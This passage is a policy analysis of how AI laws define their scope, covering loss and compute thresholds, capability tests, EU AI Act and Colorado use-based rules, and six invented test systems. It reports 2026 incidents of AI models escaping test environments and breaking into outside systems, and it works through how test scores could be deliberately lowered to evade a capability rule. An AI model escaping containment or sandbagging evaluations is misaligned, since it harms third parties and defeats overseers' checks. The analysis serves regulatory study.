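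The limit might start to apply fairly soon. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and less than 14 months at the new one. However, the sample of code was small, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change may come from how OpenAI measured the loss.

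Comparing companies by loss per token would require some care. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the total of −ln p is 90 for both. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90, while one that divides it into 130 has a loss of 0.69, which would put it inside Pachocki's danger zone. People at OpenAI replied that it wasn't hard to adjust for this, and they seem right, since testers can divide by the number of characters instead. Testers would also have to use the same text for every company and keep it out of the training data.

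### Equal loss and unequal ability

Anthropic's Kaplan replied on 4 December with his own company's loss figures and three objections. He welcomed shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it a poor basis for a limit by itself. His main evidence compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, sets out the figures:

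| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |

GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. But o3, which had almost the same loss as GPT-4o, scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, mainly because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for a model's ability but no maximum.

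He also objects that a developer could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, similarly argue that a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, even though it would predict ordinary text less accurately. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately worsening the loss would be easy, but thinks loss is otherwise harder to manipulate than most measures.

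The third objection is that if companies could no longer improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because it can teach a model to pursue rewards in ways nobody intended. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning exercises and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

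Kaplan's figures are convincing evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed "perplexity and other measurements" and had acknowledged that loss misses progress outside pretraining. The figures also come from an unusual period. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress in those years must have come from other sources. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, and loss may now account for more of the difference between models. Larsen and colleagues think even a simple limit on loss would be better than nothing, though they prefer other ways to slow development.

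### Margins, auditors and several measures

Regulators can allow for some of these errors by setting the threshold well below the level they fear. If they thought a model became dangerous once it could do 40-hour tasks, they could make safeguards compulsory at 10 hours. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that margin would give them about seven months. But the strongest models in AISI's study went from two hours to 14 just because the testers allowed more tokens, and a fourfold margin would not make up for a sevenfold measurement error.

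*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) compares late intervention to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may be weaker than expected. The comparison supports setting thresholds well below the level of capability considered dangerous, though this also imposes duties on more models that would never have hurt anyone.

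Independent testers can reduce the problem of companies testing their own products weakly, but they depend on access. METR had a great deal of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid helping competitors, but the redactions left readers unable to check much of the reasoning. A law could require that a regulator receive the full version and the public a redacted one.

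According to Faisal, Kaplan would put such auditors inside the companies to check several measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If a law uses more than one measure, it has to specify how to combine them. Suppose each of three tests misses a dangerous model 20% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 10% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated.

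| When duties begin | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One test is enough | 0.8% | 27% |
| All three must agree | 49% | 0.1% |

The first arrangement is clearly better for a trigger that leads only to closer inspection, but a legislature might want more of the tests to agree before a ban applies. In practice the errors would be related, because a tight token budget or a model that underperforms on purpose could distort the results of all three tests at once, so the real rate of missed models would be higher than 0.8%.

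### Judgement in place of a pass mark

Some companies and researchers would replace the fixed pass mark with a safety case, a developer's structured argument that its model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. Outside reviewers decide whether the argument is convincing. They can take account of a suspiciously small token budget in testing or an ability that no benchmark covers. They can also accept a dangerous ability if the safeguards are good enough.

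Westover thinks this would currently fail, because nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on loose judgements under pressure from companies, and might approve dangerous projects. The approach also focuses on releases, although a company's work can cause harm before a release if somebody steals its methods.

This criticism is strong when reviewers have only a general instruction to be satisfied. It is weaker if the law also specifies what happens when they aren't. For instance, a regulator could forbid release until the developer had answered the reviewers' objections, so that doubt counted against the developer. Mistakes would then tend to delay harmless models, which is expensive but reversible.

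Fixed tests would still be useful evidence under such a system. Twelve successful break-ins are hard to dismiss, even if no statute sets 12 as the threshold. But reviewers also need the power to act on what they find, and AISI has no legal power to stop a release. It published its results about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on the market.

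## Rules on what AI is used for

A use-based rule applies to a purpose, such as ranking job applicants or identifying faces in a crowd, regardless of the developer's technique or the number of training operations. Such a rule can treat a criminal differently from a company's own security team when both use the same model, which isn't possible with a capability test.

Legislatures ban a few uses and attach duties to a longer list of sensitive ones. General laws, such as those on fraud and discrimination, cover the rest, usually without mentioning AI.

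### Banned uses

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using AI for certain practices. They include building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils except for medical or safety reasons. These bans have applied since February 2025. According to the law firm Cooley, on 2 December 2026 the EU added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

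Most of these bans do not prohibit the underlying technology. For example, the police may not normally use live face recognition to search a crowd, but anyone may use face recognition to unlock a phone.

### Sensitive uses in Europe and Colorado

Annex III of the Act lists uses that are legal but "high-risk", in areas such as employment, education, credit, insurance and law enforcement. The duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026, but companies and governments complained that the technical standards weren't ready. In July an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the start to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices, the new date is August 2028.

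Colorado has retreated further, replacing its 2024 law on high-risk AI before it took effect. A federal court blocked enforcement of the 2024 law in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

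The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, no longer depends on a definition of AI. It covers technology that processes personal data and computes something, such as a score or ranking, that materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person. Consequential decisions are those about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. The law would cover a welfare office that used logistic regression to decide on benefits, whether or not logistic regression counts as AI.

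An organisation that uses such a tool must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against somebody, the organisation has 30 days to explain what part the tool played. That person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Colorado's legislature dropped the 2024 law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). One difficulty with such a duty is deciding what counts as fair. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and 50 from one group and 25 from the other are qualified. A perfectly accurate tool would shortlist 50 and 25, selecting one group at twice the rate of the other. An employer who wanted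 equal rates would have to pass over qualified people or shortlist unqualified ones.

### Law that applies whatever the tool

Colorado's older anti-discrimination law still applies, and the new statute makes clear that using an automated tool is no defence. Under the statute, courts divide the fault between the tool's developer and the employer when a tool contributes to discrimination. The developer is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the developer intended or agreed to. A contract can't make one of them cover the other's share.

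Under general law, a rejected applicant may never suspect that software was involved, and the duties to notify and explain help with this problem. But only the state's attorney general can enforce those duties, and the legislature gave the office $46,190 and two-fifths of an additional full-time position to implement the statute in the first year. Use-based rules apply to every employer, landlord and lender that uses such a tool, so they are much harder to enforce than rules for a few large developers.

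### One hiring tool under the EU rules

Suppose a software firm builds a product on the example chatbot that ranks job applications, and sells it to an employer. Annex III covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, which includes filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The product is high-risk because of that purpose, and it would still be high-risk if the model were a thousand times smaller. From December 2027 the companies would have different duties:

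| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and give the software firm the information it needs |
| Software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, check the quality of its data, design the product so that people can oversee it, assess its compliance and register it |
| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the product, keep its logs, and inform staff and applicants |

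The developer's duties already apply, because they depend on the model and not on the hiring.

If the employer used the general chatbot instead of the software firm to rank the applications, the employer could become the provider of a high-risk system. Article 25 of the Act gives the provider's duties to anybody who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. That makes sense for a large company that builds its own hiring system, but seems harsh on a small business whose manager pastes in twenty CVs.

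Some tools on the list can escape high-risk status. The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out four exemptions, including one for a "narrow procedural task" and one for preparing material for an assessment. A tool that turns CVs with different layouts into a single table might qualify, since the law firm Freshfields gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example. The provider decides whether an exemption applies, but must still register the system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt. Profiling includes using personal data to predict how well someone would do a job, so the ranking product would almost certainly not qualify for an exemption.

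If the employer uses the same model only to draft interview invitations, the high-risk duties don't apply, because a person has already chosen the candidates. If the software chooses who receives a rejection email, the duties apply again because it is selecting applicants.

The Act also has a loophole for older products, and the postponement gives companies longer to use it. According to Cooley, a product that is lawfully on sale before the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. An employer could therefore buy a ranking tool in 2028 that had never met those duties.

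### Regulating use instead of development

Some people think lawmakers should regulate the use of AI but not its development. Howard argues that lawmakers could ban the use of AI for election interference, discriminatory CV screening or deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). He adds that most big technology companies sell access to finished systems and don't release their models, so governments could regulate those systems without restricting open models.

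Companies have made similar arguments. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the US Senate in 2023 that rules should govern particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants Congress to punish harmful uses. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected that it applied regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. But a year later he signed a law with the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations.

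A model does no harm until somebody runs it, and most people who run one want help with a harmless task, like writing an email or a piece of code. Rules on use let researchers publish models and leave those users alone. Howard warns that if developers had to guarantee a model's safety before releasing it, only large companies would control access to AI.

Use-based rules also don't need exemptions for harmless computing. A weather simulation isn't used to make decisions about people, so the rules don't cover it, however many operations it uses.

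Colorado's legislature exempted a long list of technologies, including calculators, spell-checkers, databases and firewalls, because its definition starts with any technology that "uses computation" to help with a decision about a person. Most of these exemptions are probably unnecessary, since tools like spell-checkers are rarely used to decide things like who gets a mortgage.

The more important exemption, for spreadsheets, applies only if a spreadsheet requires human analysis and doesn't use machine learning, so the law does distinguish between techniques. An employer who scored applicants with a handwritten formula might avoid the duty to notify them, but would have to notify them if machine learning had set nearly the same weights, even though the anti-discrimination law covers both formulas.

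Rules on use can still conflict with free speech. More than half of American states have laws on deceptive AI-generated campaign material. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts have blocked the laws in Hawaii and California because they might deter parody and satire.

### Models with many uses

A general-purpose model has no single use that a law can name. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* notes that one model can write code, give medical advice and generate images, among other tasks. This is why ChatGPT caused so much trouble for the AI Act's drafters. Uuk, who works on European policy at the Future of Life Institute, notes that legislators responded during the negotiations by adding separate rules for general-purpose models.

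According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would require the provider of a multi-purpose system built on such a model to describe the system's possible uses so that officials can classify each one separately. A provider can manage this for a product with five functions, but not for a chatbot that people use for thousands of different tasks.

Colorado's law puts most of the responsibility on whoever chooses the use. A general chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. An employer who ignores those terms and uses the chatbot to rank job applicants presumably loses the exemption, because the employer intends the forbidden use. That seems fair, since the employer knows about the hiring and the chatbot's developer may not. Terms of use offer much less protection against somebody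 who wants help with a weapon.

### After a model has been released

Suppose a million people download an open model and one in 100,000 of them wants to use it for a serious attack. The law against such attacks has to deter or catch all ten of these people, because if they want to start an epidemic, missing even one could be a disaster. A law against making fake images would still do a lot of good if it caught most offenders.

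When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can close the offender's account or turn the model off. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, can also require a company to withdraw or recall a model. None of these steps removes copies people have already downloaded. Legislators can partly compensate by regulating intermediaries. For example, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires online platforms to remove intimate deepfakes when a victim reports them.

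Howard accepts this drawback. He thinks politicians have to choose between being sure that models can't cause harm and giving people outside big technology companies access to them. His argument is persuasive if the harm from misuse is mostly limited and reversible. For the most dangerous abilities, it depends on a guess about how many people would misuse them and how much damage each could do.

### Break-ins during tests

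In 2026 several AI models caused harm before anyone had used them for a prohibited purpose. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise.

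The companies were testing their models, which is a legitimate and even desirable use. General law doesn't fit well either. Computer-crime statutes in America and Europe mostly punish intentional break-ins, and nobody at these companies seems to have intended one. The victims might sue for negligence, but Europe has no special liability law for AI. The Commission withdrew its proposal for one, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a replacement.

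These incidents show a weakness in the slogan "regulate use, not development", because a company that runs a model to test or improve it is both using and developing it. A legislature could treat dangerous testing as a regulated use and require companies to disconnect a model from the internet before asking it to attack anything. That might be a good rule, but it would also regulate development.

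### The research exemption

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. In the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Lawyers therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover the break-ins, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market.

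The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that developers of advanced models must reduce serious risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. This reply is strong for models that later go on sale but weaker for models that never do, because the Act might not cover them.

OpenAI found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš (2026) quotes this finding in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that companies can't assume the Act exempts models they don't release.

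*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out how the Act could apply to a model that a company uses internally. The Act covers systems that a provider puts into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use". It therefore arguably applies when a company's staff use an unreleased model for ordinary work, but arguably not when they use it only for scientific research or are still testing it before anyone in the company can use it. OpenAI could also reply that it used its model outside the EU.

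Article 2(8) exempts some testing from the Act, but not testing in real-world conditions. A model that breaks into a real company is in real-world conditions. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and the companies testing the models thought they were running simulations, so an accidental escape may not count as real-world testing. The exemption should help least if the model was already on sale, since it covers only what happens before that.

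The Commission hasn't yet decided whether to open formal proceedings. OpenAI and Anthropic first gave it documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes this as an investigation. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales.

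This argument is harder to make under California's 2025 law, which explicitly requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally.

### Disclaimers and "advisory" tools

If a rule depends on what a product is for, the company selling it has a reason to describe that purpose differently to avoid the rule. The American data broker Spokeo did this. It sold profiles of people compiled from online and offline records and advertised them to recruiters. A 1970 law requires companies that sell such profiles for hiring to take care that they are accurate. In 2010 Spokeo changed its terms of service to say that it wasn't the kind of company the law covered and that customers must not use its profiles for hiring. But the Federal Trade Commission said that Spokeo had done nothing to stop existing customers from using them that way, including those who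 had signed up through its page for recruiters. In 2012 the company paid $800,000 to settle the case.

Employers can also call a tool advisory because a person makes the final decision. New York City requires yearly bias audits of some hiring tools, but only if the tool's score is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or overrules a human's conclusion. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered.

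Suppose software ranks 1,000 job applications and a recruiter reads only the top 50. The software has in effect rejected the other 950 applicants, because nobody has read their applications. The employer can still describe the software as advisory, because the recruiter chooses everyone who gets an interview.

Under Colorado's law, a tool "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The statute lists ranking, scoring and recommending as ways of doing so. California's privacy regulations, by contrast, exclude tools whose outputs receive meaningful human review, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The firm thinks a Colorado employer might still avoid the law if somebody reviewed every output and the information behind it, and reached an independent judgement. That would be reasonable, since the law is meant to encourage such review.

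The AI Act judges a system's purpose partly by the provider's advertising and sales materials, so a contract disclaimer doesn't help a firm whose brochure promises to find the best candidates. Gowling WLG reports that the draft guidelines warn providers not to rely on disclaimers or narrow descriptions to avoid high-risk status. A provider also can't easily avoid that status by splitting a hiring system into several small programs. According to Freshfields, the guidelines exempt only components that are truly separable and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

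The EU's new bans on sexual images go further because, for providers, they don't depend only on a system's stated purpose. According to Cooley, a provider may not sell a system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of how it works, users can get them without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban therefore covers a company that sells a "photo editor" which reliably undresses people, however the company advertises it. To enforce this rule, regulators have to find out what the software can do, so they face the same elicitation problems as anyone who tests a model's abilities.

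## Six test systems under each kind of rule

The four kinds of rule are easiest to compare when applied to the same cases. The six systems and four rules below are invented, although each rule uses wording from a real law or bill. Real statutes contain qualifiers that would change some of the results.

| Kind of rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Technique | This law applies to software developed with machine learning, including supervised learning and deep learning. |
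| Compute | This law applies to any AI model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. |
| Capability | This law applies to any AI model whose capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. |
| Use | This law applies to any system intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of people. |

The technique rule comes from the list that the European Commission attached to its 2021 draft. The compute rule follows SB 1047, as described in a California Assembly analysis, but omits the bill's extra condition that training cost more than $100 million. The capability rule adapts the definition of "high-impact capabilities" in the European Commission's *Article 3*, and the use rule shortens the AI Act's entry on hiring.

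The six systems are:

- **Weather model:** It forecasts storms and can do nothing else. Training took 1.1 × 10^26 operations.
- **Wasteful chatbot:** It took just as many operations, because its developer used poor data and old methods. It is about as good as the best chatbots of two years ago.
- **Distilled model:** It learned from a stronger model's answers. Training took only 10^24 operations, but it matches the best models on sale, including at breaking into computer networks.
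- **Hiring filter:** A simple regression scores job applicants with ten weights, which a computer fitted to 10,000 past hiring decisions. Those decisions were biased, so the filter is too.
- **Internal model:** It took 3 × 10^26 operations and is the strongest model anywhere. Only its developer's staff can use it.
- **Hand-built system:** It also matches the best models, but it consists of rules that people wrote and programs that search through them. It has no learned weights, so nobody used gradient descent. At present nobody knows how to build such a system.

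Suppose a legislature wants to prevent both catastrophic attacks and the unfair rejection of job applicants. The weather model and the wasteful chatbot pose little danger of either, so a rule is over-inclusive if it covers them and under-inclusive if it leaves out any of the other four systems.

| System | Technique rule | Compute rule | Capability rule | Use rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Covered (over-inclusive) | Covered (over-inclusive) | Not covered | Not covered |
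| Wasteful chatbot | Covered (over-inclusive) | Covered (over-inclusive) | Not covered | Not covered |
| Distilled model | Covered | Not covered (under-inclusive) | Covered | Not covered (under-inclusive) |
| Hiring filter | Covered | Not covered (under-inclusive) | Not covered (under-inclusive) | Covered |
| Internal model | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered (under-inclusive) |
| Hand-built system | Not covered (under-inclusive) | Not covered (under-inclusive) | Covered | Not covered (under-inclusive) |

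Half of the 24 verdicts are errors. The compute rule produces five of them, the technique and use rules three each, and the capability rule one. These totals aren't a fair ranking, because the six systems were chosen to be difficult cases. In practice, the technique rule would also cover millions of spam filters and phone keyboards, while the compute rule would cover very few models.

The count also depends on what each law is for. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) judges over-inclusiveness "according to the regulation's objective". By that standard, a hiring law makes no error by leaving out a model that can hack. If the use rule is meant only for hiring and the other three only for catastrophes, the use and capability rules make no errors, while the technique and compute rules make four each. This count assumes that somebody already knows what every system can do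 and what it is for.

### The words that cause the errors

The compute rule covers the weather model because it applies to "any AI model". SB 1047 would have covered it too, since training the model would cost about $122 million at $2 per chip-hour. California's current law, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies only to foundation models, so it excludes a model that only forecasts storms. It still covers the wasteful chatbot, which is clearly a foundation model. This error arises because the 10^26 threshold reflects how much computing the developer used rather than how good the result was.

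No other computing-power threshold would help with the hiring filter, because one low enough to cover it would cover almost anything that anybody trains. Fitting the filter's ten weights takes roughly 60 million operations if the computer goes through the 10,000 past decisions 100 times. A games console that performs 10^13 operations per second does that many in six millionths of a second.

The distilled model and the hand-built system both fall outside the compute rule because the word "trained" limits the count to operations in a model's own training run. That count leaves out most of the work behind the distilled model and is zero for the hand-built system. A regulator could cover the distilled model by lowering the threshold to just under 10^24, if the law allowed it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill with nearly the same wording as California's law, would let the regulator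 raise the threshold but not lower it. The bill went to committee in July, according to LegiScan.

The term "machine learning" causes all three of the technique rule's errors. It wrongly covers the weather model and the wasteful chatbot, and it misses the hand-built system. The Commission's full list would have covered the hand-built system, but also almost all other software, a breadth that *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) criticized. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft bill in the House, names machine learning and neural networks only as examples. Its definition also includes any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human". That might cover the hand-built system, but a court would have to decide what the phrase means.

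Schuett wanted the EU to distinguish between techniques, because a recruiting system based on simple statistics "would not pose the same risks" as one based on supervised learning. That distinction is hard to apply to the hiring filter, which is both. It is a regression, which is a simple statistical method, but it is also supervised learning because it learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Those examples are past hiring decisions, which are also the source of its bias.

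The capability rule leaves out the hiring filter because of the words "most advanced", though a program doesn't need advanced abilities to reject people unfairly. The same words exclude the wasteful chatbot, but only because of how far behind it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. The wasteful chatbot is two years behind, but an equally wasteful one eleven months behind would be covered.

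A lawyer could also argue that the rule covers the weather model because it forecasts storms better than the best chatbots. A regulator can avoid this by using tests of general ability, which the weather model would fail. But if the hand-built system could only hack, it would fail them too, so the rule would miss it. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that its own definition has this gap.

The problem with the use rule is the word "intended". Adding "or to attack computer networks" wouldn't change any of the verdicts, because none of the developers intends that. The legislature could instead refer to foreseeable misuse, a term the AI Act already defines. That would probably cover the distilled model, but only after somebody had found out what the model could do, so the use rule would become a capability rule.

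Real statutes differ most from these short rules in how they treat the internal model. The AI Act has research exemptions, and its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes research models and prototypes that aren't yet on the market. California's law covers internal use and requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months.

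A rule can also impose fewer duties if a developer learns late that it applies, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). If the distilled model's developer learns only after training that the capability rule applies, it is too late to impose duties on earlier steps, such as choosing the training data.

### Changing one thing

Suppose each developer wants to escape a rule and may change only one thing: the method, the size of the training run, the effort put into testing, or the stated purpose.

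| Developer of the | Rule | Change | Cost to the developer | Does the danger fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | Compute | A run one-tenth smaller | Slightly worse forecasts, but a saving of $12 million | There was hardly any |
| Wasteful chatbot | Compute | A much smaller run, with up-to-date methods | Some engineering, but a saving of over $100 million | No, but it was low |
| Internal model | Compute | A run just over two-thirds smaller | About seven months of progress | A little, for a while |
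| Distilled model | Capability | Half-hearted testing | A poor published score | No |
| Hiring filter | Technique | The same formula, written by hand | An afternoon's work | No |
| Hiring filter | Use | A label saying "for information only" | Almost nothing | No |
| Hand-built system | Capability | A switch to machine learning | Rebuilding everything, and the rule still applies | No |

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers will stop training at the threshold and release models that are more biased and make more mistakes. The weather model's developer would give up the least by doing this, because a run one-tenth smaller would barely affect the forecasts. But any loss of accuracy would give the public worse storm warnings and no extra safety.

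For the internal model, the cut reduces the danger somewhat. On the sixfold estimate, using a third as many operations sets a developer back about seven months. But Ansari lists four ways other researchers have identified to avoid this delay: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model that is already trained, and using more computation for each answer. California's wording limits the first, because it adds the operations used in the original training run to those used in any later fine-tuning.

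### Failing a test on purpose

The distilled model's developer can't change the method or the size of the run to escape the capability rule, because the rule mentions neither. That leaves the tests. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission, work through an example that combines four standard tests, each scored from 0 to 1:

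score = 2.60 × general knowledge + 3.27 × science + 2.30 × mathematics + 1.98 × programming − 5.25

The weights come from a statistical analysis of more than 30 models. A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as well as the reference model, GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

If the distilled model gets 85% in general knowledge, 80% in science and 95% in the other two, its score is 3.64, far above the line. It would still score 1.03 if its developer made it fail every science question. Cheating on a single test is therefore rather ineffective when several are combined.

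But the study also suggests saving money on testing by clearing any model that scores below 65% in general knowledge, without running the other tests. The distilled model's developer would then only need to lower the model's score on that one test by 21 percentage points to have it cleared. The 65% threshold is an illustration, but any shortcut of this kind creates the same loophole.

To address this, Hobbhahn and colleagues would specify exactly how to run the tests, forbid developers to train on the test questions, and let the regulator's result override the developer's if the regulator got a much better one with the same method. They suggest avoiding tests that cost more than about $1,000 each, so repeating all four would be cheap. They also expect a low score to put off customers. That is a deterrent for the distilled model, which is on sale, but not for the internal model, which has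 no customers. A regulator would need access to the internal model to check its score.

The wasteful chatbot is about as good as GPT-4o, so a rule that uses GPT-4o as its reference could easily cover it, even though it would no longer be considered advanced. The study recommends updating the tests and thresholds every six months, and the "not covered" verdict in the table holds only if someone does so.

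### Changing the label on the hiring filter

The hiring filter's developer can avoid the technique rule by copying the ten fitted weights into a formula and calling it company policy. Each applicant's score stays the same.

The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act suggest that relabelling the filter wouldn't take it outside the use rule, because officials wouldn't accept the label. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI* describes a functional test, based on whether the AI meaningfully shapes people's access to jobs. Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself change the classification, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. A provider who claims one of the Act's exemptions also has to record which one applies, why it applies and why the system does no profiling, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains.

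If these guidelines hold, the developer can escape the rule only by giving up the market for filtering job applicants, and the filter would then stop rejecting people. Applicants may not be much better off if the employer goes back to a biased manager, but general discrimination law covers the manager.

### When escape removes the danger

These attempts suggest that a description resists evasion when a developer can escape it only by giving up whatever makes the system dangerous. The definition of murder is like this, because the only way to avoid it is not to kill. "Filters job applicants" works in much the same way for unfair hiring. "Trained with more than 10^26 operations" doesn't resist evasion, since a developer can use fewer operations and keep the system's dangerous ability.

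The wording of a rule can matter as much as its kind. A rule for systems "intended to be used for recruitment" and a rule for systems "used for recruitment" are both use-based, but a disclaimer might take a system outside the first rule and would not take it outside the second.

A rule that covers "machine learning" is hard to escape only because developers have no good alternative yet. If somebody found one, the rule could fail quite suddenly, since a powerful system wouldn't become safe just by giving up machine learning, as the hand-built system shows.

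In theory, a capability rule fits the principle best, because the hand-built system's developer can't escape it by changing methods and would have to make the system weaker. In practice, a developer can keep the ability and hide it from the tests, so how hard the rule is to evade depends on how hard the tests are to fail on purpose.

A good description must be hard to escape and must also leave out systems that were never dangerous. A law on "anything that uses electricity" would be almost impossible to avoid, but it would cover toasters. Schuett gives the example of industrial robots and vending machines, which can both move physical objects but pose very different risks. A vending machine's maker could escape a rule about moving objects only by making a machine that doesn't work.

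How hard a developer tries to escape a rule also depends on the duties it imposes. For the internal model's developer, giving up seven months of progress is a large sacrifice to avoid $1 million of outside testing, but a small one to avoid a ban on the model.

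## Laws that combine several descriptions

Most of the laws now in force for advanced models combine several descriptions. The EU's rule tests a model's ability and uses the number of training operations as evidence that the model passes. California's law covers a certain kind of model that meets a threshold for training operations, and the developer's revenue determines how heavy the duties are.

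### The EU's presumption

The AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its strictest class, models with systemic risk, if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must test the model for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, though that number isn't part of the definition. The presumption shifts the burden of proof. Without it, officials would have to test each large model and show that it was among the best before its developer had any of these duties. California's rule on killings where the victim dies more than three years later is similar, because the time limit determines who must prove the point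 but the point can still be disputed.

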